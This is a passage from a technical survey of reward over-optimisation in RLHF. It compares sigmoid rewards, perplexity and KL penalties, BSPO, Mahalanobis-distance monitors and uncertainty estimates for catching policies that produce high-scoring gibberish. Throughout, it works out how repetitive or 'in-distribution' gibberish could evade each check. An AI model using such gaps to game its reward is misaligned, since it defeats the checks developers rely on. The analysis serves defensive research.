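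$$r_{\text{RL}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

They average this over several reference answers. After the policies had trained for one pass through the data, a language model judged them against the starting model. The policy trained on the sigmoid reward won 70.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, and the one trained on the raw reward won 0.1%.

The sigmoid helps by adding little reward for very high scores, though it doesn't detect gibberish or change the order of the scores. An answer 4 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.982, and gibberish 26.3 points above it gets 1.000, so switching to gibberish gains 0.018 instead of 22.3. The KL penalty can easily exceed that smaller gain. For the 100-token string from the earlier example, which has a KL divergence of 1,382, the penalty would be 6.9 points at the study's coefficient of 0.005. The policy would therefore lose heavily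 by switching under the sigmoid, although it would still gain under the raw reward.

Fu and colleagues also tried clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean, but the policy trained this way won none of its comparisons. This is probably because the mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the limit too. The sigmoid's main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers have more time to stop training. It does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run.

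The sigmoid also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no critic, a second network that predicts rewards and can become unstable when rewards are very large. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If the responses in a group score almost the same, this division can turn a gap of 0.018 back into a large advantage.

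### Energy-based reward models

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) describes a similarly named method that corrects a reward model's scores instead of flagging unfamiliar text. It adds a small network that takes the reward model's internal state $h$ and a candidate score $r$, and returns a number $f(h,r)$ measuring how well they fit together. The method then adjusts the original score in up to 50 steps to maximize $f$. In one example, the original model gave 7.10 to a polite refusal to argue that one gender is superior and 10.59 to a speech making that argument. The correction lowered these scores to 6.46 and 0.49.

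If the original score lies outside the range from −2 to 2, the adjustment starts from a random value inside that range. The final score can still fall outside it, as the refusal's 6.46 did. A score outside the range also doesn't mean that the text is unlike the training data. The smallest reward model's scores on its own training data had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so if they were roughly normal, about 40% of them lay outside the range.

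In reinforcement learning with a 44-million-parameter reward model, the corrected scores delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. On an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 93.1% to 93.4%. Lochab and Zhang did not test gibberish.

Using the largest value of $f$ as a detector assumes that no score fits a very strange text well, but the training objective gives no reason to expect this. The objective compares the fit of different scores for the same $h$, so adding any function of $h$ to $f$ leaves the loss unchanged. A difference in the largest value between two texts may therefore mean nothing, which is the same problem as with $C(x)$.

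## Likelihood and distance tests on the outputs of trained policies

To catch high-scoring gibberish, a detector needs information that the reward doesn't contain. It could use the text's probability under a language model, or how far the reward model's internal state is from its states for ordinary responses. Researchers have applied such tests to policies that went wrong in training, and have also included them in the training objective. How much we can learn from a result therefore depends on what the policy was optimising.

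### Perplexity and the KL penalty

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token a probability of about 0.000045 (a log-probability of -10 nats), the perplexity is about 22,000. A simple detector flags any response whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

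The KL penalty already does much the same job. We can split the divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The part with $\pi_0$ measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the starting model. The part with $\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. If a policy nearly always writes the same string, its entropy is close to zero, and the KL divergence is approximately $T$ times the logarithm of the perplexity. In that case the penalty is a likelihood test that lowers the reward as perplexity rises, instead of rejecting responses above a threshold.

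Suppose such a policy writes 2,048 tokens of gibberish at 10 nats per token. The divergence is about 20,480 nats, so a penalty coefficient of 0.01 subtracts about 205 points from the reward. TOMPA's gibberish scored only 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the penalty would far exceed the gain. Choosing at random among a thousand such strings would reduce the divergence by only 6.9 nats.

The break-even coefficient here is about 0.0013. Miao and colleagues tried five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 in their 2024 dialogue experiments, and 0.001 gave the strongest policy. At 0.001, the penalty would take 20.5 points off the gibberish's score, which is not enough to cancel its advantage. This is only a rough comparison, because their reward model's scores were on a different scale from the Skywork model's. But the coefficient that gives the best answers may be too weak to rule out gibberish.

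### Nonsense that a language model finds probable

The figure of 10 nats per token is also an assumption, and a poor one for repetitive text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. This held for most of the phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

Suppose the 2,048 tokens are a 64-token fragment written 32 times. The model's loss is 10 nats per token on the first copy and 0.05 on the later copies, which it can now predict.

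| | All tokens at 10 nats | Repeated fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 20,480 nats | 739 nats |
| Perplexity | about 22,000 | 1.43 |
| Penalty at 0.01 | 205 points | 7.4 points |
| Net gain from a 26-point reward | −179 points | +19 points |

These numbers are invented, but TOMPA's strings are similarly repetitive. A perplexity of 1.43 is lower than that of most ordinary prose, so a perplexity detector would rate the repeated string as unusually predictable.

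Similar failures occur with images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. The paper attributes this to the house-number pictures having similar average pixel values but less variation.

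An input can have a high likelihood without being typical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads. Yet all heads would turn up only about once in $3\times10^{15}$ attempts, while sequences with about 70 heads are common as a group because there are so many of them. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads.

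We could also flag text with very low perplexity, but this would catch some tables, code and quotations. Counting repeated phrases is a more direct way to detect repetition. It would have caught the German-to-English translations in which Pang and colleagues found increasing repetition despite stronger KL penalties, but it would miss the short, low-perplexity strings in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

Averaging creates another gap. Adv-RM found that one Nemotron reward model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle. Take a response with 950 ordinary tokens at 1 nat each and 50 gibberish tokens at 10 nats. Its perplexity is 4.3, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary part alone, a difference that could easily arise between two good answers. The KL penalty adds up costs instead of averaging them, but at a coefficient of 0.01 it would charge only about 5 points for the gibberish. (If the reward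 model's errors have heavy tails, a policy may need to pay almost nothing.)

### Tokens that the preference data do not support

A KL penalty compares a response with what the starting model would write, but the reward model's reliability depends on the preference data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each token against the preference data. Its reward model keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the layer that computes the score. The two are trained together, so the model learns both to rank the preference pairs and to predict the next token of the responses in them.

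The network therefore also estimates each token's probability in the preference data, given the text before it. The test labels a token unsupported if this probability is below 0.0001, and labels a response unsupported if it contains at least one such token.

The threshold corresponds to 9.2 nats. If the network gave the gibberish about the same probabilities as in the examples above, both 2,048-token strings would fail at their first token, and the answer with gibberish in the middle would also fail. An ordinary phrase repeated endlessly would pass, and so would a string in which every token has a probability of 0.001, though its perplexity is 1,000.

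To check whether the test detects text that the reward model scores wrongly, Dai and colleagues collected responses from standard PPO runs that optimised only the reward, with no KL penalty and no term for unsupported tokens. They paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, then counted how often the proxy reward model and a larger gold model gave the same one the higher score.

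| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy on supported responses was about the same as on the held-out test set. On unsupported responses it was much closer to chance (50%), and the share of unsupported responses grew during training.

Response length and training stage may explain part of the gap. A longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported token. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 40% of 512-token responses would fail the test, but only 10% of 100-token ones. The PPO policies' responses grew to nearly the 512-token limit, so many unsupported responses probably came late in training, when the policy had already learned to exploit the proxy. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same training step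 would control for both. We also can't determine from the accuracies how often the test raises false alarms, or whether any of the responses were gibberish.

### Training a policy to stay within the data

Dai and colleagues then built the test into training, in a method called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). It changes the reward that PPO's critic learns to predict after an unsupported token:

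$$V_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if the last token had probability above } 0.0001\\ -15 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value −15 is meant to be lower than any real prediction, so the critic steers the policy away from the particular token that fell outside the data. A penalty on the whole response would also discourage the ordinary tokens around it.

The paper proves that an idealised version of this procedure keeps improving the policy until it reaches the highest reward model score possible using only supported tokens. If some nonsense made of supported tokens scored highest, the idealised procedure would converge to a policy that produces it.

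Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Under BSPO, both proxy and gold rewards kept rising at all three proxy sizes, and the gold reward ended higher than under a KL penalty or either of two ensemble methods. BSPO also remained stable at KL distances where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to over-optimise. This supports the view that distance from the starting model is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable.

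The number of unsupported tokens stayed low too, but training had targeted exactly that. The gold reward is better evidence because BSPO had no access to it. In a further test, GPT-4o compared the policies with the starting model, and the reward model came from an existing preference dataset instead of gold-model labels:

| Training method | Win rate at step 79 | Win rate at step 158 |
|---|---|---|
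| Standard PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The method was not very sensitive to the threshold. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement, probably because they flagged too many or too few tokens. Unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem because, as Dai and colleagues note, the preference data may contain no suitable response, and the test then can't be used to identify a safe one.

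### Measuring distance from familiar responses

Distance tests ignore the probability of the words and look at the vector that the reward model computes from them. Plain distance from the average familiar vector is a poor measure, because some features vary more than others and some vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the response's vector, $\mu$ is the average of the familiar vectors, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

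Suppose two features, length and detail, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, since longer answers usually contain more detail.

| Response | Length | Detail | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Long and empty | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 8.94 |

The detailed and padded responses are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, and neither feature is extreme on its own. But long answers with little detail almost never occur in the familiar set, so the padded response is far more unusual. If the familiar vectors follow a normal distribution, about 12% of them are more unusual than the detailed response, and practically none are more unusual than the padded one.

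This measure fits the theory that high scores come from weights that training never corrected, because the distance grows fastest along directions where familiar responses hardly differ. In the earlier example of a feature that was zero throughout training, gibberish with a value of 50 for that feature would be infinitely far from the familiar responses.

### Outliers in a compressed space

InfoRM, the 2024 reward model by Miao and colleagues, compresses each response into a short vector, with 128 numbers in its best version, and computes the score from that vector alone. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training maximises

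$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The network outputs a distribution $p(s\mid x,y)$ over vectors instead of a single vector. The second term pulls that distribution towards the same standard normal for every response. This penalizes keeping information about the response, so the network should keep only what helps to predict preferences. Policies trained on InfoRM did write shorter answers than those trained on a standard reward model.

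Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM to monitor policies trained on other reward models. Their measure, the Cluster Separation Index, groups a policy's responses into clusters, finds the centre of each one and measures its distance $d_i$ to the nearest response from the starting model. It then weights each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds them up:

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

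For example, if 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and 10 form another at a distance of 8, the index is 98. If the distant cluster grows to 40 responses and the near one shrinks to 60, the index rises to 332.

For a policy trained on a standard reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared in plots of the vectors at the same time, and most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised lay far from the starting model's responses. The policy was trained only to raise the standard reward model's score, not to avoid outliers in InfoRM's space, so the jump doesn't show that the index would detect over-optimisation in a policy trained to keep the index low.

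The index describes a batch of responses, so it can't be used to decide whether to reject a particular one. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. They acknowledge that this signal is somewhat delayed.

### The 2025 follow-up

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to fifteen datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and replaced the cluster index with the Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses. In a comparison on one model and dataset, this distance clearly separated the responses GPT-4 had labelled as bad from the rest, but the groups overlapped heavily under ordinary distance.

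The new measure also works on a single response. If the familiar vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least as far out. The method flags a response if that probability is below 1%, and the share of flagged responses is called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. This share stayed low early in training with a standard reward model and then rose sharply. Using this signal to decide when to stop training gave better policies than a KL penalty in tests on two datasets.

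The researchers did not measure the 1% false alarm rate. To bring the familiar vectors closer to a normal distribution, they kept only those within a high-probability region. This presumably removed some ordinary but unusual responses from the reference set, so the test would flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

GPT-4 labelled responses by much the same criteria as in the 2024 study, so its labels again don't show how many were gibberish. The paper's examples are all fluent, such as an answer about Christmas traditions that ends in a long string of good wishes.

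A developer can't simply apply the outlier test to an existing reward model, because outliers in the standard reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to bad responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that the test works only in InfoRM's compressed space, so using it requires training an InfoRM model, at least as a monitor.

### Putting distance into the reward

The follow-up also trained policies with the distance as a penalty:

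$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\gamma\,D_M(s)\big]$$

These policies were therefore optimised against the detector as well as for the reward. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to scoring each response with the least favourable weights the data allow, provided that the score is a linear function of the vector and the preference data resemble the starting model's responses. The penalty is largest for unusual vectors, because uncertainty about the weights affects their scores the most.

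GPT-4 compared policies trained on InfoRM with the distance penalty against those trained on InfoRM with no penalty or a KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the distance-penalised policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Starting model | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
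|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some over-optimisation late in training. It clearly beat the KL penalty on helpfulness prompts. Miao and colleagues think this is because a KL penalty restricts the policy's choice of words, while the distance penalty lets it use any wording that produces a familiar vector.

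Few responses were outliers after this training, but the penalty directly discouraged outliers. GPT-4's verdicts are more informative, because policies that had learned to write nonsense with familiar vectors should have lost many more comparisons than they did. However, each policy started from fluent text and made only one pass through the prompts, with a low learning rate. That is a much weaker search than TOMPA's, and the study did not include a deliberate attack on the distance measure.

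### Gibberish in the middle of the cloud

A distance test allows any wording because it measures only the vector, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a gibberish string from a good answer with the same vector. InfoRM also gives the two the same reward, because it computes the reward from that vector. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that compressing human preferences into a score can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same value.

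The encoder must map many texts to the same vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{2{,}306}$ responses of 512 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, while a vector of 128 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take at most about $10^{616}$ values. This doesn't prove that any gibberish shares a vector with a good answer, since gibberish might have its own separate regions. But nothing in training enforces that separation, because the encoder is never trained on gibberish. If strange inputs produce weak internal signals, as Kang and colleagues found in other networks, some gibberish may even be mapped close to the centre of the training texts' vectors.

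Such gibberish need not score higher than every good answer to be a problem. It only has to score higher than what the policy would otherwise write. The distance test does limit how much higher, at least if the score is a linear function of the vector:

$$r(s)-\bar r\;\le\;\sigma_r\,D_M(s)$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of familiar responses. A response that scores 20 standard deviations above average must therefore be at a distance of at least 20.

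The limit is loose when there are many dimensions. With 128 independent, normally distributed features, the typical familiar response is at a distance of about 11.3, because small deviations in all the features add up. The 1% threshold is about 13. A response that is average in every direction except the one that raises the score could therefore score nearly 13 standard deviations above average and still pass. InfoRM computes its score with a small nonlinear network, so this limit doesn't apply to it exactly, and the true limit could be tighter or looser.

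A KL penalty would still reduce the reward for gibberish that has a familiar vector but improbable tokens. The follow-up compares the two penalties as alternatives, but a developer could use both. Gibberish would then avoid a large penalty only if it had a familiar vector and contained enough repetition or other predictable text to keep the KL penalty low.

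## Uncertainty estimates checked against known errors

Developers can also build a reward model that outputs an error bar with each score. A good error bar would be wide for gibberish, so developers would know to discount even a high score. Several studies have compared such error bars with errors of known size, nearly always on readable text.

### Where an error bar comes from

A reward model's score can be uncertain because the model lacks data (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). Collecting more judgements doesn't remove aleatoric uncertainty. A warning about gibberish has to come from epistemic uncertainty, because readers hardly disagree about random code fragments. A perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would be close to zero for these fragments.

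*RewardUQ* catalogues the main methods:

| Method | Where the estimate comes from | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | Several reward models trained with different random seeds or data samples | Lack of data |
| Ensemble of heads | Several small output networks on top of one frozen language model | Lack of data |
| Ensemble of adapters | Several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) that each adjust the same language model | Lack of data |
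| Dropout at test time | Repeated scoring with random parts of the network switched off | Lack of data |
| Laplace approximation | How sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights | Lack of data |
| Predicted mean and variance | A second output for the spread of the reward | Noise in judgements |

An ensemble's error bar is the standard deviation of its members' scores. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the constant $C(x)$, which can distort this measure. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 42 and 40. Both models score the first answer 2 points higher, but the standard deviation for each answer is 28. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to centre scores on zero.

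The Laplace approximation needs only one model. In its simplest form it treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and computes

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1}h},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(h_w-h_l)(h_w-h_l)^\top$$

where $h$ is the response's internal state, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are those of the preferred and rejected responses. Each pair reduces the uncertainty only along the direction in which its two responses differ. Take the earlier two-feature network, in which the second feature was zero throughout training. With 1,000 pairs that differ by 2 in helpfulness and $\lambda=1$, the good answer gets an error bar of 0.05 and the gibberish gets one of 50, far larger than its score of 13. But like the Mahalanobis distance, this error bar can't distinguish gibberish from a good answer with the same internal state.

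A predicted variance works differently. The model of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response and learns both from comparisons:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\int\sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\big)\,dz$$

When the means differ by 1.5, the probability is 0.82 with no spread and about 0.67 with a combined standard deviation of 3. The wider spread raises the loss slightly when the label agrees with the model's prediction and lowers it more when the label contradicts it, so the network learns a wide spread where labels often contradict its predictions. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of label noise should. But the loss contains no term that widens the spread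 for text absent from the training data.

### An oracle that makes the error known

The first careful test of ensembles for language reward models gave a negative result. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) were partly motivated by the gibberish problem, and cited the GPT-2 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues as one reason to want uncertainty estimates. They built all the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained language model, usually one with 417 million parameters, and gave each member a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned each member's whole network on people's choices between summaries, using a separate bootstrap sample in which each comparison had an equal chance of being counted twice or left out.

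The first test was active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. The algorithm could pick 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Picking the ones the ensemble members disagreed on most was no better than picking at random. This could mean that the uncertainty estimates were poor, that the algorithm used good estimates badly, or that all the comparisons were about equally informative.

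Gleave and Irving trained an oracle, a reward model fitted to all the human comparisons. They drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, then trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data. Because the labels came from the oracle, they knew the true probability for every pair and could measure an ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's disagreement was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The paper equates a correlation of 0.36 to 13% of the variance. If both quantities were roughly normal, flagging the most uncertain tenth of pairs at that correlation would catch about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors, compared with a tenth of them when flagging at random.

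The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated. When they gave a preference a 70% probability, people agreed about 70% of the time. So a reward model's confidence can be right on average even when its uncertainty estimates do little to identify which predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model, but they didn't test this by pretraining several models separately. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Results improved slowly as the ensemble grew, so they guess that thousands of members might be enough. The study covers only one task, and even its out-of-distribution test set consisted of readable summaries of news articles.

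### Confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* compared four newer designs: 20 small heads, eight adapters, 20 random dropout patterns and a Laplace approximation for the last layer. It left out predicted variances and ensembles of full models. It started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from existing reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, with up to 8 billion. The adapter and dropout methods ran only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

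Each method gives a response an interval around its score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With 100 made-up pairs, the counts might be:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 48 | 32 |
| Wrong order | 4 | 16 |

The confident-true rate (CT) is 48% and the confident-false rate (CF) is 4%. High-scoring gibberish with a narrow interval would add to the confident-false rate. To rank the methods, the paper combines both rates with the accuracy $a$:

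$$\frac{\text{CT}}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{\text{CF}}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

The score in the table is 0.46. If every interval had zero width, all predictions would be confident and the score would be 0.40. A reward model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate would get 0.62. The ranking score therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and a more accurate reward model can rank higher even if its uncertainty estimates are worse.

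Model size and starting point mattered most. Starting from an existing reward model helped, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. The Laplace method did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. According to the paper, the Skywork starting points led to higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. Gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

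The final results all come from RewardBench, which tests chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. None of these categories tests gibberish, so the study does not show whether any of the four methods would give gibberish a wide interval.

### Unfamiliar subjects

Two studies measured how ensembles respond to subjects missing from their training data, with different results. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three 8-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds and used the largest gap between their scores as the uncertainty. The gap was much larger on numerical calculations than on ordinary data. They chose calculations because language models are bad at them. The variances their models predicted also rose, so predicted variance can sometimes increase with unfamiliar text as well as with noise. But Sun and colleagues found that an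 ensemble of five reward models had about the same uncertainty on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text.

The type of training data may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Lou and colleagues trained on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, which fix the level of the scores. The five models in the other study learned from comparisons, so each could have its own $C(x)$, and differences between those constants could hide any change in real disagreement.

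Sun and colleagues' own uncertainty measure did rise on the unfamiliar subjects, but it has a flaw that matters for gibberish. It's the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two normal distributions the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are far apart. Now give ordinary answers a mean reward of 17.5 and gibberish one of 43.8, close to the averages that Zhang and colleagues found, and assume a standard deviation of 2 for both. The overlap between gibberish and ordinary answers is about $4\times10^{-10}$, so the gibberish appears almost perfectly certain. Even if the model gave the gibberish a standard deviation of 26, the overlap would be only 0.30. As with the energy score, a very high reward makes strange text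 look safer.

### Disagreement about adversarial responses

Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with response quality, as measured by a gold model, in the synthetic setup from their attack experiments. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was practically unrelated to quality. On responses from the Adv-RM attack, the correlation was −0.70. The attacked model's scores were similar on both sets.

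The −0.70 correlation doesn't show that disagreement catches gibberish in general, because Adv-RM searched for responses that maximise disagreement. TOMPA's search didn't use disagreement, so the correlation could be much weaker for the strings it found.

It is also somewhat unclear what the correlations measure, because just before reporting them the paper redefines uncertainty as the quantity that the attack maximises, which is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed. The −0.70 may therefore mean only that the second model gave bad responses low scores. But then the −0.05 would mean that its scores hardly tracked quality on ordinary responses, which would be odd for a model trained on the gold model's labels.

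Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is informative, but that disagreement can't be used to rank responses when it is low. Their data support this for the kind of response their search produces.

### How much to subtract for uncertainty

Even with reliable error bars, a developer has to decide how far uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer by imagining an adversary. The reward model supplies a distribution $p$ over the possible rewards of a response. The adversary can replace it with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for the KL divergence between them:

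$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The minimum is at $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$ with $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which moves probability towards low rewards. The KL divergence of $Q^*$ from $p$ is then $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]/\beta-\log Z$. Substituting this cancels the expected reward and leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

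If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the expectation equals $\exp(-\mu/\beta+s^2/2\beta^2)$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The general formula approaches the plain average of an ensemble's scores as $\beta$ grows, and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. Developers already use both rules, as well as a third that subtracts a multiple of the variance, and the formula covers all three.

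For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty. At $\beta=0.02$, the formula subtracts 25 points for each unit of variance. TOMPA's gibberish scored 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers, so a standard deviation of about 1.03 in the gibberish's score would cancel that lead if the scores of GPT-5's answers had no uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.1 would lower the gibberish's score by 0.25 points. The result therefore depends on how accurately the standard deviation is estimated, and with five reward models the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%.

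The normal assumption can also fail badly. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 10, the other two give it 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The general formula gives 0.8, but the normal formula gives −9.8, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal assumption as the default for small ensembles, because these have too few members to estimate the shape of the distribution. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they name calibration as a precondition.

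### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty with a single model. It predicts quantiles of the rating a response would get, such as the value that a tenth of ratings fall below, and the median serves as the reward. They hold out 20% of the training data to find how wide the intervals must be to contain 90% of actual ratings. This is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees that the intervals will also contain 90% of ratings, on average, for new data from the same source.

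They then change GRPO so that uncertain responses have less influence. If $n_i$ is the noise variance computed from a response's interval, and $v$ is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{v}{v+n_i}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt v}$$

In the paper's example, a padded answer scores 20, a good concise one scores 8, and the average of the four responses is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for the others, the formula changes these advantages to about +0.38 and −0.20. The padded answer loses most of its influence, but training still encourages it and discourages the concise one, because the method does not correct the distorted average.

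To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
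| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Calibrated quantiles | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The new method performed best on all three datasets, by 0.016 to 0.030. The ensemble's gain over choosing at random was only 0.03 to 0.07, which is consistent with the weak correlations Gleave and Irving found.

The abstract also says that the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments only test predictions on fixed data. The guarantee doesn't extend to a policy's output, because it requires new responses to resemble random draws from the source of the held-out data, and a policy that selects responses for their scores breaks this condition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable.

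### How far offline checks reach

An uncertainty estimate that works poorly on readable text might still work on gibberish, because small differences between the members of an ensemble could grow into large disagreements far from the training data. Good results on readable text don't guarantee success on gibberish either, because estimated uncertainty can rise as text gets closer to the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found this in policies trained by direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. As the training setting $\beta$ increased, the policies' responses moved closer to the reward model's training data, but the reward ensemble's uncertainty about them rose.

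*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement within an ensemble reflects the errors that differ between models and cannot be used to detect an error they all share. No amount of calibration on ordinary text removes this limit. If five reward models score a gibberish string 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45, the standard deviation is only 1.6, even though the string should have scored below a good answer that received 17.

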